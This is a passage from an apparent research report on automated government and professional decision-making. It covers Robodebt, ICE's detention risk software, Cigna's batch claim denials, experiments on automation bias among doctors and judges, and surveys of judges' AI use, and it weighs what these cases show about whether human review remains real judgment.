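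In February 2015 officials told ministers in a written brief that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, signed the brief, agreeing that the departments should develop the proposal and work on the legal changes. Less than two weeks later, officials wrote in a draft for Cabinet that no legislation was required. They had kept averaging in the plan but removed any mention of it. They also wrote, falsely, that the way the department assessed income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March.

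The honest course would have been to ask Parliament to retrospectively change the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier. The Royal Commission thought this would certainly have met opposition. Officials avoided that debate by describing the scheme as a continuation of existing practice.

By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many cases of people with plainly wrong debts, as well as a young man's suicide. The minister for human services responded with improvements to the process, including a manual step before the department averaged anyone's income, but the calculation itself remained unlawful. By July he knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families saw the scheme as a factor. He did not order a comprehensive review, and the scheme continued until late 2019.

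Several bodies outside the department could have stopped the scheme earlier. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined it in 2017. Officials gave him a new internal opinion that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort". When he pressed them for the 2014 advice, they explained why it contradicted the new opinion by giving a false account of how the plan had changed. He reported in April that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

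Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, reached the opposite conclusion in a number of cases and set debts aside because an average could not prove what someone had earned. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level. Human Services did not appeal. It corrected the debts of those who had won but kept averaging everyone else's income. In 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but officials never had the draft finalised.

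Two lawsuits in the Federal Court ended the practice in 2019. In the first, brought by Madeleine Masterton, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case. But its lawyers recommended seeking advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who concluded in September that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government then settled the second case, brought by Deanna Amato, and the court declared that averaged income was not enough to show that a debt existed. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone.

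The Australian government later repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of $1.751 billion. The original budget package, most of it Robodebt, was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years.

### Two inquiries and an old exception

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023 and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. It also called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes this passage. The commission made 57 recommendations, two of which concern automated decisions in general. It recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation, with published rules and a clear way to seek review, and a body with the power to audit automated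 systems.

The commission referred six people to Australia's new National Anti-Corruption Commission. The agency's report *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), published in March, found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled the Department of Social Services in 2015 by claiming that the revised plan would not involve averaging, and the other had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The agency cleared the remaining four, including Morrison. It did not refer the two officials for prosecution, because some of the key evidence was inadmissible in court.

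The two inquiries disagree about how new averaging was. The Royal Commission found that officers had previously used it rarely, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the result was reliable. Several officials told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that averaging was a long-standing last resort, used when an officer had investigated thoroughly and still could not find enough information. Both inquiries accepted that two of the scheme's designers honestly believed Robodebt did the same thing in principle.

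If the later account is right, the designers kept averaging, the last resort, but removed the investigation that was supposed to come before it. A method reserved for a few difficult files became the standard treatment for anyone who did not answer a letter. Each official could see a familiar method in the new system. In 2015 a policy director supported the plan on the condition that recipients had a chance to correct their income and that averaging came last, which it did on paper.

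### Software that stopped recommending release

When US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests someone for an alleged immigration offence, the law sometimes requires detention, for example after certain crimes. Otherwise, ICE may release the person while the deportation case continues, with or without bond, which is money the person forfeits by failing to appear. Under the regulations, an officer decides whether this particular person is dangerous or likely to flee.

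In 2013 ICE introduced the Risk Classification Assessment, a program to help with this decision. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) describes how it worked. The software combined criminal and immigration records with answers from an interview, then rated the person's danger to the public and risk of flight as low, medium or high. Originally, it could recommend release, release on bond, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor. The officer had to agree with the recommendation or give reasons for disagreeing, and a supervisor made the final decision.

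ICE then narrowed what the software could recommend. It removed the option to recommend bond in February 2015, under President Obama, and the option to recommend release in June 2017, under President Trump. After that, the software could only recommend detention without bond or refer the case to a supervisor. The law did not change, and officers kept the power to release people.

Until June 2017, an officer who wanted to release a low-risk person could accept the software's recommendation, but after that the officer had to overrule it. The NYCLU, a civil liberties group in New York, exposed the consequences by requesting ICE's records in 2018 and then suing to get them.

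In *Velesaca v. Wolf*, a lawsuit over detention by ICE's New York office, the plaintiffs presented an analysis of those records by the political scientist David Hausman. According to Judge Hellerstein's summary of the results, the share of people released without bond, among everyone whose custody the office decided, fell from about 16 percent before 6 June 2017 to under 2 percent afterwards. The change was greater among people whom ICE's own software rated as low risk on both measures.

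| Decision for low-risk people in New York | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bond | 348 (40%) | 9 (3%) |
| Offered bond | 61 (7%) | 3 (1%) |
| Detained without bond | 465 (53%) | 310 (96%) |
| Total | 874 | 322 |

ICE denied having a policy against release. A deputy director of the New York office said officers still considered each person individually, and denied release so often because most of the people they arrested had criminal convictions or pending charges. This could explain a fall in releases across all cases, but it does not explain the table well, because the software had already taken criminal history into account when it rated these people low-risk. According to the complaint, immigration judges later granted bond to about 40 percent of detainees who had a full bond hearing, often after weeks or months in jail.

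Koulish and Evans found that supervisors began rejecting the software's recommendations in 2017 before ICE changed it, so the software did not make officers stop releasing people that year. For people rated a low risk to the public, supervisors overruled about 15 percent of recommendations in February and almost 40 percent in May. Washington had just instructed officers to enforce immigration law against everyone, whatever their risk. When ICE removed the release recommendation in June, the disagreement quickly fell.

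ICE judged the software partly by how often officers overruled it, so the agency treated disagreement as a fault to correct. It could produce near-perfect agreement by changing the recommendations to suit the officers, even if no one assessed the cases more carefully. An auditor who looked only at the override rate would have thought the system had improved.

The earlier change to bond is better evidence of what the software itself could do. The New York office set bond for 559 people in 2014, 45 in 2015 and one in 2016, according to Koulish and Evans. Supervisors could legally have continued to offer bond, but they almost never did after the software stopped recommending it. Even this evidence does not isolate the software's effect, because the Obama administration had announced new enforcement priorities a few months earlier, and ICE adjusted the risk scores at the same time.

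### A court order and what followed

Federal courts cannot review ICE's individual discretionary decisions to detain people. The plaintiffs in *Velesaca* therefore argued that officers had exercised no discretion, and that an unannounced policy had replaced the individual decisions the law requires. They needed statistics to show this, because each file contained a decision that an officer had formally made. Hellerstein noted earlier cases in which courts had inferred a policy from an agency's conduct even though the agency denied having one. In one, regulators claimed to have departed from a schedule of fines in only 8 of more than 300 cases.

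The plaintiffs filed the lawsuit in February 2020. COVID-19 had made detention more dangerous, so Hellerstein heard the argument by telephone on 31 March and granted a preliminary injunction the same day. According to the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, the plaintiffs' lawyers later returned to court, alleging that the agency had kept using the altered software despite the order. The parties settled in March 2022. PoliticsNY's *Bronx Defenders secure settlement with ICE to end its secret practice* (2022) reported that the agreement secured a fair release assessment for everyone ICE arrested.

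Three years later, the plaintiffs' lawyers said that the practice was back. By their count, the New York office released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8 percent (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *Reported*, 2025). Most of that period fell under President Biden, so a change of president does not explain the rate. These are one side's figures, and the people arrested in 2024 may have differed from those arrested earlier. If the figures are accurate, the settlement restored the right to an individual assessment but did not lastingly restore the chance of release.

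### Who approved what

The five questions for historical cases produce different answers for each system.

| Question | MERS | Robodebt | Detention software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the formal rule unchanged or silent? | Mostly silent, since recording was usually optional; the rule on affidavits was unchanged | Unchanged: benefits depended on fortnightly income | Unchanged: an officer had to assess each person |
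| Did anyone authorise the change beforehand? | No public body authorised the whole | A Cabinet committee did, on a misleading description; Parliament did not | ICE approved the edits internally |
| Did it come in small steps? | Yes, as lenders joined and registered loans | Only partly: officials turned an old exception into a mass programme | Yes, through successive edits |
| Did the real decision-maker change? | Counties lost track of loan sales, and affidavit signers stopped checking | Software replaced compliance officers in most cases | Probably, from individual officers to those who set policy and edited the software |
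| What happened when an authority examined it? | Courts split, and the database survived | The government conceded in court and repaid the money | A judge ordered individual assessments, but detention reportedly returned to nearly 100 percent |

MERS is the closest of the three to practice-led change. No public body decided to move the record of mortgage sales into a private database, and by the time courts considered this, millions of loans depended on it. MERS is weaker evidence about human judgment, because county clerks had never exercised much of it. Robo-signing is more relevant to that question, but the companies involved broke a clear rule on a large scale, and the authorities penalized them.

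Robodebt is partly a case of senior officials approving an unlawful plan. They had legal advice against it, and some of them concealed the problem from colleagues, Cabinet or the Ombudsman. A defender of gatekeeping could reasonably argue that this was a failure to enforce the rules and is weak evidence about gradual change. The courts eventually enforced the law, and the government paid for breaking it.

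But the accounts of the Royal Commission and the National Anti-Corruption Commission both indicate that a committee of elected politicians formally approved Robodebt without considering the averaging that made it illegal. Robodebt was part of one of 51 proposals that the social services portfolio submitted for that budget. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that ministers on the committee relied on the finance department's summaries and, for lack of time, usually paid little attention to the full proposals. According to the Royal Commission, the officials' wording was likely to mislead ministers about the use of averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought that other departments must have understood the averaging, since the promised savings depended on it, and that none of them objected.

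The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that if the government had obtained competent independent legal advice before the Cabinet decision, the scheme would very likely have gone ahead only with new legislation, if at all. The government has since changed its budget rules so that proposals must state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on that point.

The detention software falls between the other two cases. Somebody at ICE approved each edit, but the agency never announced that it would stop releasing low-risk people, and it denied in court that it had. Congress had left officers with discretion, and ICE changed how they used it by editing a list of options. In the Dutch agencies that became system-level bureaucracies, discretion moved from caseworkers to the people who designed the software. In New York, however, supervisors' decisions also shaped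 the software.

### What this kind of evidence leaves out

Lawsuits and inquiries are good at establishing how a system worked and who knew about its faults, but intent is hard to prove, even with the emails. Without the Royal Commission's powers, the public might never have learned that officials deleted mention of averaging from the Cabinet paper. But the two Australian inquiries examined much of the same evidence and disagreed about what Morrison should have noticed. The Royal Commission thought the contradiction between the two documents should have prompted an obvious question, while the later inquiry thought a busy minister could rely on his department's assurance.

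Lawsuits also tend to stop once the parties have what they want. The Australian department tried to end the Masterton case by cancelling her debt, which would have left the legal question open. Most of the claims about ICE come from the plaintiffs, and a settlement avoids a full trial of the facts.

The larger problem is that only some systems end up in court. Robodebt sent demands for money to hundreds of thousands of people, some of whom could prove from their payslips that the demands were wrong. Families knew when ICE had detained a relative. People are much less likely to sue over software that overpays them, or that refuses them something without their knowing a machine was involved. They may also have no reason to complain if the software decides well, even though it has replaced human judgment just as completely. Officials at the Dutch student grants office spent years pressing a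 button to accept the computer's decisions. Two scholars of public administration brought this to light by writing about it, without any lawsuit.

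## Experiments and field studies: does a required human decision stay a human judgment?

Researchers can use experiments to study decisions that never lead to a lawsuit or an inquiry. They can give doctors deliberately wrong advice and count how many notice, or show judges a recommendation in some cases, withhold it in others, and compare the decisions.

The results bear on every law that lets software recommend but requires a person to decide. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI, from the White House's national framework to state bills. The evidence on whether it works is mixed. In several experiments, doctors gave wrong answers because software had suggested them, while judges given risk scores have often kept deciding much as before.

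### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

Many American states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, met this requirement. An algorithm compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of the tests and procedures Cigna accepted for it. Claims that did not match went to a company doctor for denial. Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patient's file, and one recalled that it took about ten seconds to sign 50.

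Cigna's internal records showed that its doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many such cases they had handled.

Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, himself a physician. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test. Cigna expected few patients to appeal, and one company document put the share at 5 percent. When Cigna officials considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, they estimated that it would produce over 17,800 new denials a year and save about $2.4 million.

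If the former employees are right, the list determined the outcome, and the decisions were human only in that a doctor's name was on each letter. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, said its doctors did not reject claims unexamined, and described the system as a way to pay routine claims faster. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. ProPublica could not establish how many claims the system approved, so the denials do not show how Cigna handled claims in general.

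A former executive said the company's lawyers had cleared the idea. Maryland's insurance regulator thought a doctor who rubber-stamped the software's output would have trouble complying with state law. By then the practice was more than a decade old, and it needed nothing more advanced than a list of matching codes.

Robo-signers swore to mortgage records they never checked, and in both industries the employer organised the work so that nobody would check. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other information shows it is wrong, is a different problem because it affects people who do check.

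*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. They saw a suggested rating beside each image and believed it came from a new AI product, but no such product existed. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

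| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All of them could see the image, and even the most experienced were wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. The experiment can't show how often this happens in hospitals. A real product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would probably soon lose its users' trust.

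### What oversight laws assume

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined about 40 policies and found that they assume people can oversee an algorithm effectively. Some restrict only "solely" automated decisions. Others stress that officials remain free to disagree with the algorithm, or call for "meaningful" human involvement.

If a rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automation, an agency can avoid it by adding a person who approves everything. A right to disagree doesn't help an official who cannot tell when the software is wrong. Requiring meaningful involvement addresses the problem more directly, but somebody still has to define it and check that it happens.

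Green concludes from the experimental literature that people are unable to do what human-review policies ask of them. He also argues that these policies do harm, because a promise of human review makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm and to blame the front-line official when it fails. He would require an agency to justify an algorithm and produce evidence that its staff can supervise it before using it. This is also a gatekeeping rule, but it applies to the whole system instead of to each decision.

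"Unable" is too strong for some of the newer evidence. In trials of language models, professionals catch many errors, though far from all.

### Doctors with language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. It tested 44 physicians who had just completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the original recommendations, while the other half received a version in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

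The physicians given flawed advice scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9 percent. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points for that score and 18 points for the single most likely diagnosis. Nobody had to use the advice, but about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The trial had no group working without AI, so it is unclear how much of the 14-point difference came from wrong advice lowering one group's scores and how much from correct advice raising the other's. The physicians also knew that their mistakes would not harm any patient.

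Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided the first difficulty by recording each doctor's answer before and after the advice. The 46 physicians, nearly all qualified dermatologists, each answered 16 questions. They then saw an answer from CORA, a language model that searches medical literature and cites its sources, and could change their own.

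The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent with CORA. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When they had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6 percent of the time, so Chanda and colleagues are right that the physicians did not defer blindly.

Within that average, physicians who had initially been right held firm far less often when they judged that at least one citation supported CORA's wrong answer. They did so in 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 where they judged that no citation supported it. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random. A doctor who already found the answer convincing may have read the source more generously. Still, the finding casts doubt on solving automation bias by making software show its evidence. *AI Consilium (2026)* summarises an earlier experiment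 by Jabbour and colleagues with a similar result, in which visual explanations failed to protect clinicians from systematically biased recommendations.

Researchers at Columbia University found that clinicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own opinion, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The order may matter, so a rule could require professionals to record their own view before seeing the AI's suggestion. This would probably help but would not be enough, since the dermatologists had all committed to an answer and many still gave it up.

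Some doctors have the opposite problem and gain little from AI that outperforms them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4. Those physicians scored only 2 percentage points higher than the ones using conventional resources, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, a later trial with 70 clinicians, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested workflows in which AI gave either the first opinion or the second. Both workflows improved diagnosis, as *AI Consilium* reports, but the clinicians still did not reliably outperform the AI alone.

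The harm from deferring to software also depends on how often the software is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI. The model's answer was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. In 32 readings the diagnosis became less accurate after the AI's advice, and 12 of those met a strict definition of harm from adopting its error. These low numbers are reassuring for patients, but they are weaker evidence that the pathologists were vigilant, because the model was right 98 percent of the time and they had few errors to catch.

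### Courts with language models

When a defendant in a debt case does not respond, the court has to check the creditor's papers itself. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied this review at the Superior Court of Los Angeles, where staff attorneys have an average of four minutes to check a case file of about 55 pages against more than a dozen legal requirements.

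In an audit of 188 cases that the court had approved, 4 percent had defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a debt too old to sue on, and another 10 percent called for a smaller award. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none on the grounds examined, although six had major defects. No AI was involved, so comparing AI-assisted review with careful human judgment would overstate how carefully the court had been reviewing cases.

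The researchers worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build an assistant that checks each requirement and quotes the relevant passage from the file. They tested it on 66 law students, who had up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the requirements and took about a quarter less time than those without it. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students would have avoided. Only 18 cases had defects that should have reduced the award, and assisted students rejected 94 percent of them, compared with 61 percent for unaided students.

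The task suited the tool well, because readers can check a quoted date much faster than they can find it. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that novices in a four-hour session differ from court staff who have handled hundreds of cases. The study also cannot show how an overloaded court would use the time saved, for example whether it would check each file more thoroughly or cut the four minutes to three.

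In a much larger experiment, described in *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 judges in Pakistan's trial courts into three groups. The first group received JudgeGPT, an assistant built on Pakistani statutes and rulings, and training in how to use it. The second received the assistant with only a general course on technology and law, and the third received the course alone. A district with the median share of judges in the first group resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3 percent. Appeals fell slightly, and measures of writing quality held steady or improved.

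Chat logs showed the judges used JudgeGPT mainly to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting. Training shifted them towards improving and summarising text, and away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify. Mehmood and colleagues think these uses are more likely to preserve the judge's own role. That seems right for polishing a paragraph, but it is less clear when a judge asks the assistant what the law is and then applies the answer. The experiment did not plant errors, so it cannot show how often judges would have caught them. A low appeal rate may mean only that the losing side saw nothing to object to.

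### Judges and risk scores

American courts have used a simpler kind of software for much longer. Risk assessments turn facts such as age and criminal record into a score for how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit another crime. The judge sees the score and can ignore it.

The leading case on this arrangement is *State v. Loomis*, from Wisconsin. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and to using a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included high risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial program whose maker keeps the formula secret. The judge mentioned the scores when sending him to prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a secret formula, and that a score based on other people's behaviour violated his right to an individual sentence.

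In 2016 the state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence and allowed judges to consider such scores as advice. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports containing a score must also carry written warnings about its limits. These conditions mostly govern what judges write. A judge who relied heavily on a score could usually find other reasons in the file, and an appeal court would have trouble detecting that reliance. Statistics on large numbers of decisions are better evidence of how judges use the scores, and they suggest that many judges do not rely on them much.

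A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Releases without bail payments rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, according to a study by law professor Megan Stevenson that The Intercept (2020) reported. By the start of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared because judges were returning to their old habits.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied sentencing for nonviolent felonies in Virginia. Defendants who scored below a cut-off received a recommendation for an alternative to jail or prison. Defendants just above and just below the cut-off are nearly alike, so a sudden difference in their sentences shows the effect of the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter.

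The recommendations influenced judges, but fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative got one. Overall imprisonment did not change, Stevenson and Doleac found no robust fall in reoffending, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. One reason was that young people reoffend more and get higher scores, but judges have traditionally been more lenient with them. The scores raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and would have raised it by 15 points if judges had followed them fully.

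The first randomised field trial of risk scores with real judges covered 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. Imai and colleagues compared cases in which the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used bail score, with cases in which the judge did not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, report that judges followed the recommendation 70 percent of the time, but were wrong about reoffending about as often with the score as without it. Judges might have made most of the same decisions without the score, so the 70 percent does not measure deference. One county's result also cannot rule out larger effects elsewhere.

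Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that risk scores have had modest effects at most and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They think this should calm fears that software is causing automation bias in courts, and they are probably right about risk scores.

People who overrule a machine do not necessarily judge well. In Virginia, judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores. A study of 62 bail judges by Angelova and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also review, found that some improved on the algorithm by overriding it. Others did worse, for instance by jailing people because they had an out-of-state address, which predicts little. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large criminal courts, describes judges who still made the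 decisions themselves but cited scores selectively to justify harsh pretrial conditions.

### Why some people defer and others do not

Time pressure, the most obvious explanation, accounts for only some of these cases. It was decisive at Cigna, because nobody can review a medical file in 1.2 seconds. But bail judges also decide within minutes, and in Kentucky they drifted back to their own habits. The Pakistani physicians had more than twelve minutes per case and still followed bad advice.

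The quality of the advice explains more. Researchers often measure a risk score by the chance that it ranks a person who goes on to offend or miss court above one who does not. Random guessing would score 50 percent, and six common bail tools scored 64 to 73 percent in a review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite. A judge who pays little attention to such a score loses little, and may have information about the defendant that the tool lacks. Language models give better answers to many questions and also give reasons. The dermatologists almost never abandoned a correct answer when CORA's evidence looked weak, which suggests that they were responding to the apparent quality of the argument and not simply obeying a machine.

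Blame matters too, and *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies it in Kentucky. Judges there could already see defendants' risk levels before June 2011, when a new policy added a recommendation not to demand money bail from people at low or moderate risk. The recommendation gave judges no new information about the defendant, so it should have made no difference if information was all they wanted.

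In fact, lenient decisions for these defendants rose by about 50 percent. Part of that rise may have come from judges who had ignored the risk levels until the policy made them look, so Albright attributes a rise of 30 to 40 percent in cases near the cut-off to the recommendation itself. Leniency increased by about 15 percentage points even for people with minor charges and no risk factors, whom judges could recognize as low-risk without software. Albright's explanation is that a judge who releases someone on a recommendation can share the blame if that person commits a crime. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because some judges may instead have read the recommendation as the legislature's wishes.

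The same motive might explain why sentences in Virginia fell on average after courts adopted a risk score for sex offenders, even though the score could only extend the recommended maximum sentence. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political protection for leniency they already favoured. Immigration officers in New York lost that kind of protection when their software stopped recommending release.

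At Cigna, a wrong denial hurt the patient rather than the doctor, few patients appealed, and the scorecards measured speed. A doctor who stopped to read files would have fallen behind for no personal benefit. Judges, by contrast, have secure positions, issue public decisions under their own names, and cannot easily be disciplined for disagreeing with a score. This difference in accountability fits the evidence well, but the professions and the tools they used also differed. A proper test would vary the pressure on the same people doing the same work.

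If these explanations are right, the judges stayed independent of the risk scores because the scores were weak, the judges had their own aims, and their employers could not punish them for overriding the scores. Those conditions could change, and officials with less protection and better software may behave more like the insurance doctors.

### From simple scores to current AI

Most of the evidence of resistance concerns formulas that add up a few facts about a defendant. Even the trials with language models used systems, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, that are now well behind the best. Better models make fewer mistakes, which is good for the people affected, but they also make the human reviewer harder to justify.

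A hypothetical agency has 10,000 cases and uses software that gets 2 percent of them, or 200, wrong. A reviewer catches 60 percent of the errors, which removes 120, but also mistakenly overrides 2 percent of the 9,800 correct answers, which adds 196. The agency ends up with 276 wrong decisions instead of 200. Its managers would have a defensible reason to discourage overrides, and a reviewer who wanted to be accurate would learn to agree with the software.

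A Medical Economics article reports that where AI alone outperformed people, adding a human to check its work made the results worse. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. The article attributes part of the problem to experts' distrust of algorithms. On this view, doctors should defer to AI more often, and a law that protects their judgment also allows some of their mistakes.

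That argument is sound if the only goal is accuracy on cases like those in the test. It is weaker when people disagree about the right answer, as when Virginia's judges chose to be lenient with young defendants. It also assumes that the software will keep working as it did in the test, and that someone would notice if it didn't.

### Loss of skill

People who check software's work need to be able to do that work without it. The best-known evidence that they may lose this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

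In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish colonoscopy centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to highlight possible growths. Afterwards the doctors worked with the AI on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations without AI from the three months before its introduction with 648 without AI from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

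The study was observational, and critics have offered other explanations. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 before, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers did not record. And three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. Perhaps the doctors kept the skill but got used to waiting for the software to direct their attention, which would be easier to reverse. A study that followed similar centres without AI over the same months could separate some of these possibilities.

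Courts have no equivalent of the detection rate, because nobody can count the sound legal arguments that a judge failed to think of. A similar loss of skill among judges would therefore be much harder to notice. Licensing might not reveal it either, since professions usually test competence most thoroughly at entry. A doctor or judge who could no longer recognise the software's mistakes might still be qualified to approve its decisions.

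## Surveys and incident records: AI use in courts, medicine and government since 2023

The evidence on how many judges, doctors and officials have started using AI in their own work, and whether anyone gave them permission, comes from surveys, letters by judges whose rulings contained errors, and results published by governments that had planned to use AI. Experiments don't provide this evidence because they study how people respond to software that researchers give them.

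"Using AI" can mean using it to find information, draft a decision or determine the outcome. For example, a judge ruling on a request to dismiss a lawsuit may ask a chatbot for earlier cases on the point, have it write the ruling, or dismiss the lawsuit because the chatbot recommended it. *AI Jurisprudence* (Datzov, 2024) draws similar distinctions between AI-assisted, AI-led and AI-automated judges. A rule that only a judge may decide cases clearly forbids only the third use, which outsiders cannot detect because the judge signs the ruling either way.

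The levels also overlap. The law often gives a judge a list of factors and leaves her to balance them. Schwartz (2026), herself a judge, points out in *The art of judging in the era of AI* that a chatbot can summarise those factors accurately and still make one result look inevitable when several were open. She calls this "discretion flattening" and writes that "the weighing was the judging". She accepts that a forceful brief from a lawyer can do the same, but thinks people give more weight to a machine's analysis. If she is right, some of the AI use that judges report as research already affects outcomes.

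### What American judges report

The best survey of American judges is *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, by Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026). In December 2025 they sent a questionnaire to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal judges in the courts they studied, and 112 replied. About 62 percent of those had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22 percent did so weekly or daily. ChatGPT was the second most popular tool, after the AI research function in Westlaw, a legal database that lawyers have used for decades.

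| What judges said they used AI for | Level of use | Share of 110 judges |
|---|---|---|
| Legal research | Finding information | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | Finding information | 15.5% |
| Editing orders, opinions and other filed documents | Drafting | 2.7% |
| Drafting such documents | Drafting | 1.8% |
| Informing decisions | Between finding information and settling the outcome | 4.5% |
| Making decisions | Settling the outcome | 1.8% |

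The 1.8 percent who said they used AI to make decisions were two of 110 judges. The survey offered "make decisions" as a box to tick without explaining it, so the two may have meant anything from scheduling a hearing to deciding who won. Even if the judges who replied were typical, this result is compatible with a true share from almost zero to about 6 percent.

The 112 judges who replied may not have been typical. Sixty-nine of them had used AI at work. The share for the whole sample could be anywhere from 14 percent, if none of the 390 who did not reply had ever used it, to 91 percent, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but random selection does little to make the results representative when more than three quarters of the sample does not reply. Judges who use AI against the advice of their own court also have an obvious reason not to answer.

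Fifteen of the judges who did answer ticked "I don't use AI in my work" after reporting, a few questions earlier, that they used particular AI tools. Three of the fifteen used one weekly. Jaitley and colleagues think the judges may have forgotten or may use the tools too little to count it. People may also stop thinking of a tool as AI once it is part of a familiar database.

Judges know even less about their staff's use of AI. Of the 108 judges who answered a question about this, 39.8 percent said clerks or others in their chambers used AI for legal research, somewhat more than the share who did so themselves. Several wrote that they did not know what their staff did. After finishing a memo, one judge's clerk asked an AI tool, out of curiosity, to write the same memo, and ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake.

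Federal judges mostly approved this use of AI themselves. Each judge sets the policy for his or her own chambers, so one who wants to use AI seldom has to ask anyone. A third of the judges permitted AI, and some of these encouraged it. 20 percent prohibited it, 18 percent discouraged it without a formal ban, and 24 percent had no official policy.

Judges and staff in state courts seem to have adopted AI faster than the courts themselves have. The Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026) reports a survey of 116 judges and other court staff, carried out with the National Center for State Courts. An "overwhelming majority" already used AI in their work, mostly public chatbots such as ChatGPT. But a little over 10 percent said their court had built AI tools into its operations, and more than 70 percent said it had no plans to do so within a year. About half worked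 in a court with an AI policy, principles or committee.

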